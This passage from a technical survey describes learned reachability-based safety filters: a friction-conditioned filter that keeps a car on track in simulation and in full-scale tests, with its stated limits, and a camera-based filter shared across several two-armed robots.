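A network can also learn $V$ in advance for a range of conditions. *Context-Conditioned Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability for Adaptive Safety Filtering* (Sahin, Yazoglu and colleagues, 2026) does this for a car that must stay within the edges of a track. The car model has eight state variables, including speed, sideslip and steering angle. The network also receives the friction between tyres and road, the assumed strength of the disturbance and the shape of the track ahead. When the road gets slippery, the filter gives the network a lower friction value and immediately gets a new safe set.

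The driving controller used in simulation was designed to take corners too fast, and without a filter it left the track in every trial. The table compares two filters on tracks that neither was trained on. One was trained only for a friction coefficient of 0.92, and the other was given the correct value.

| Real friction | Left the track, filter trained for 0.92 | Left the track, filter given the real value |
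|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 100% | 0% |
| 0.6 | 100% | 0% |
| 0.92 | 0% | 0% |
| 1.2 | 43.3% | 0% |
| 1.6 | 53.3% | 0% |
| 2.0 | 53.3% | 0% |

Covering the whole range of friction levels reduced the car's average speed only slightly, by at most 0.45 m/s compared with filters trained separately for each level.

The filter doesn't estimate friction itself, and assuming the wrong value can be dangerous. With a real friction of 0.92, errors of 0.1 were harmless, but an error of 0.2 in either direction made the car leave the track in about 40% of trials. Assuming low friction is therefore not a safe default, unlike assuming a wide disturbance bound, which always makes the guarantee safer because it still includes the true disturbance. A friction value that is too low describes a different car, and commands that suit weak tyres can carry a car with good grip off the track.

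A filter can instead consider several friction values and use the lowest $V$ among them, which is closer to how the Berkeley method uses an interval. Sahin and colleagues tried this with friction values within 10% of the assumed value. The filter prevented every violation in their tests and reduced average speed by about 3% on new tracks at a friction of 0.92.

The team then put the filter in a full-scale electric car on a closed test area and told a professional driver to try to leave the marked corridor. The filter changed the driver's commands 84% of the time and often reversed the steering near the edge. The car reached 20.8 m/s and accelerations of about 1 g, and it stayed inside the corridor in every session. It also stayed inside when the assumed friction ranged from 0.80 to 1.00 on a surface measured at 0.92.

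In another test, an autonomous racing controller drove ten laps with each of three versions of the filter. Average lap times differed by only 3.1%, even though one version had never been trained on the shape of that course.

These are the most demanding hardware results for a learned $V$ described here, but they have clear limits. The car drove on only two simple courses, and only on dry pavement. Errors in the assumed friction stayed within the range already found harmless in simulation. The car counted as inside the line if its centre of gravity was, so a wheel could cross without counting as a violation. The measured accelerations differed from the model's by up to 3.2 m/s² in some directions, and the method does not show how large a difference it can tolerate.

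Sahin and colleagues call their safety function an "uncertified certificate". Existing statistical checks usually apply to one model and one set of constraints, and extending them to a continuous range of friction values and track shapes would take further work. These tests show that a learned filter can restrain a driver who is trying to fail, which is a large part of what a learning robot needs. They don't show how the filter would affect learning, because no policy was learning on board.

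### Filters that work from camera images

All these methods assume the robot's state is available as a short list of numbers, but a robot arm in a cluttered kitchen has only camera images of the objects around it. Filters for such robots apply reachability to compressed images, or latent states, as in the Jenga experiment by Seo and colleagues. *CrossSafe* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2026) uses the discounted rule to train a single such filter for several two-armed robots. The latent state describes the position and motion of each link as well as the scene, because the same hand movement may be safe for one arm but swing another arm's elbow into an obstacle.

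The team trained the filter on four robots and tested it on a fifth, all in simulation. Without further training, the filter reduced the fifth robot's collisions but did not eliminate them. Training on four robots worked better than training on one. If the image network fails to detect an obstacle, the safety calculation omits it too.
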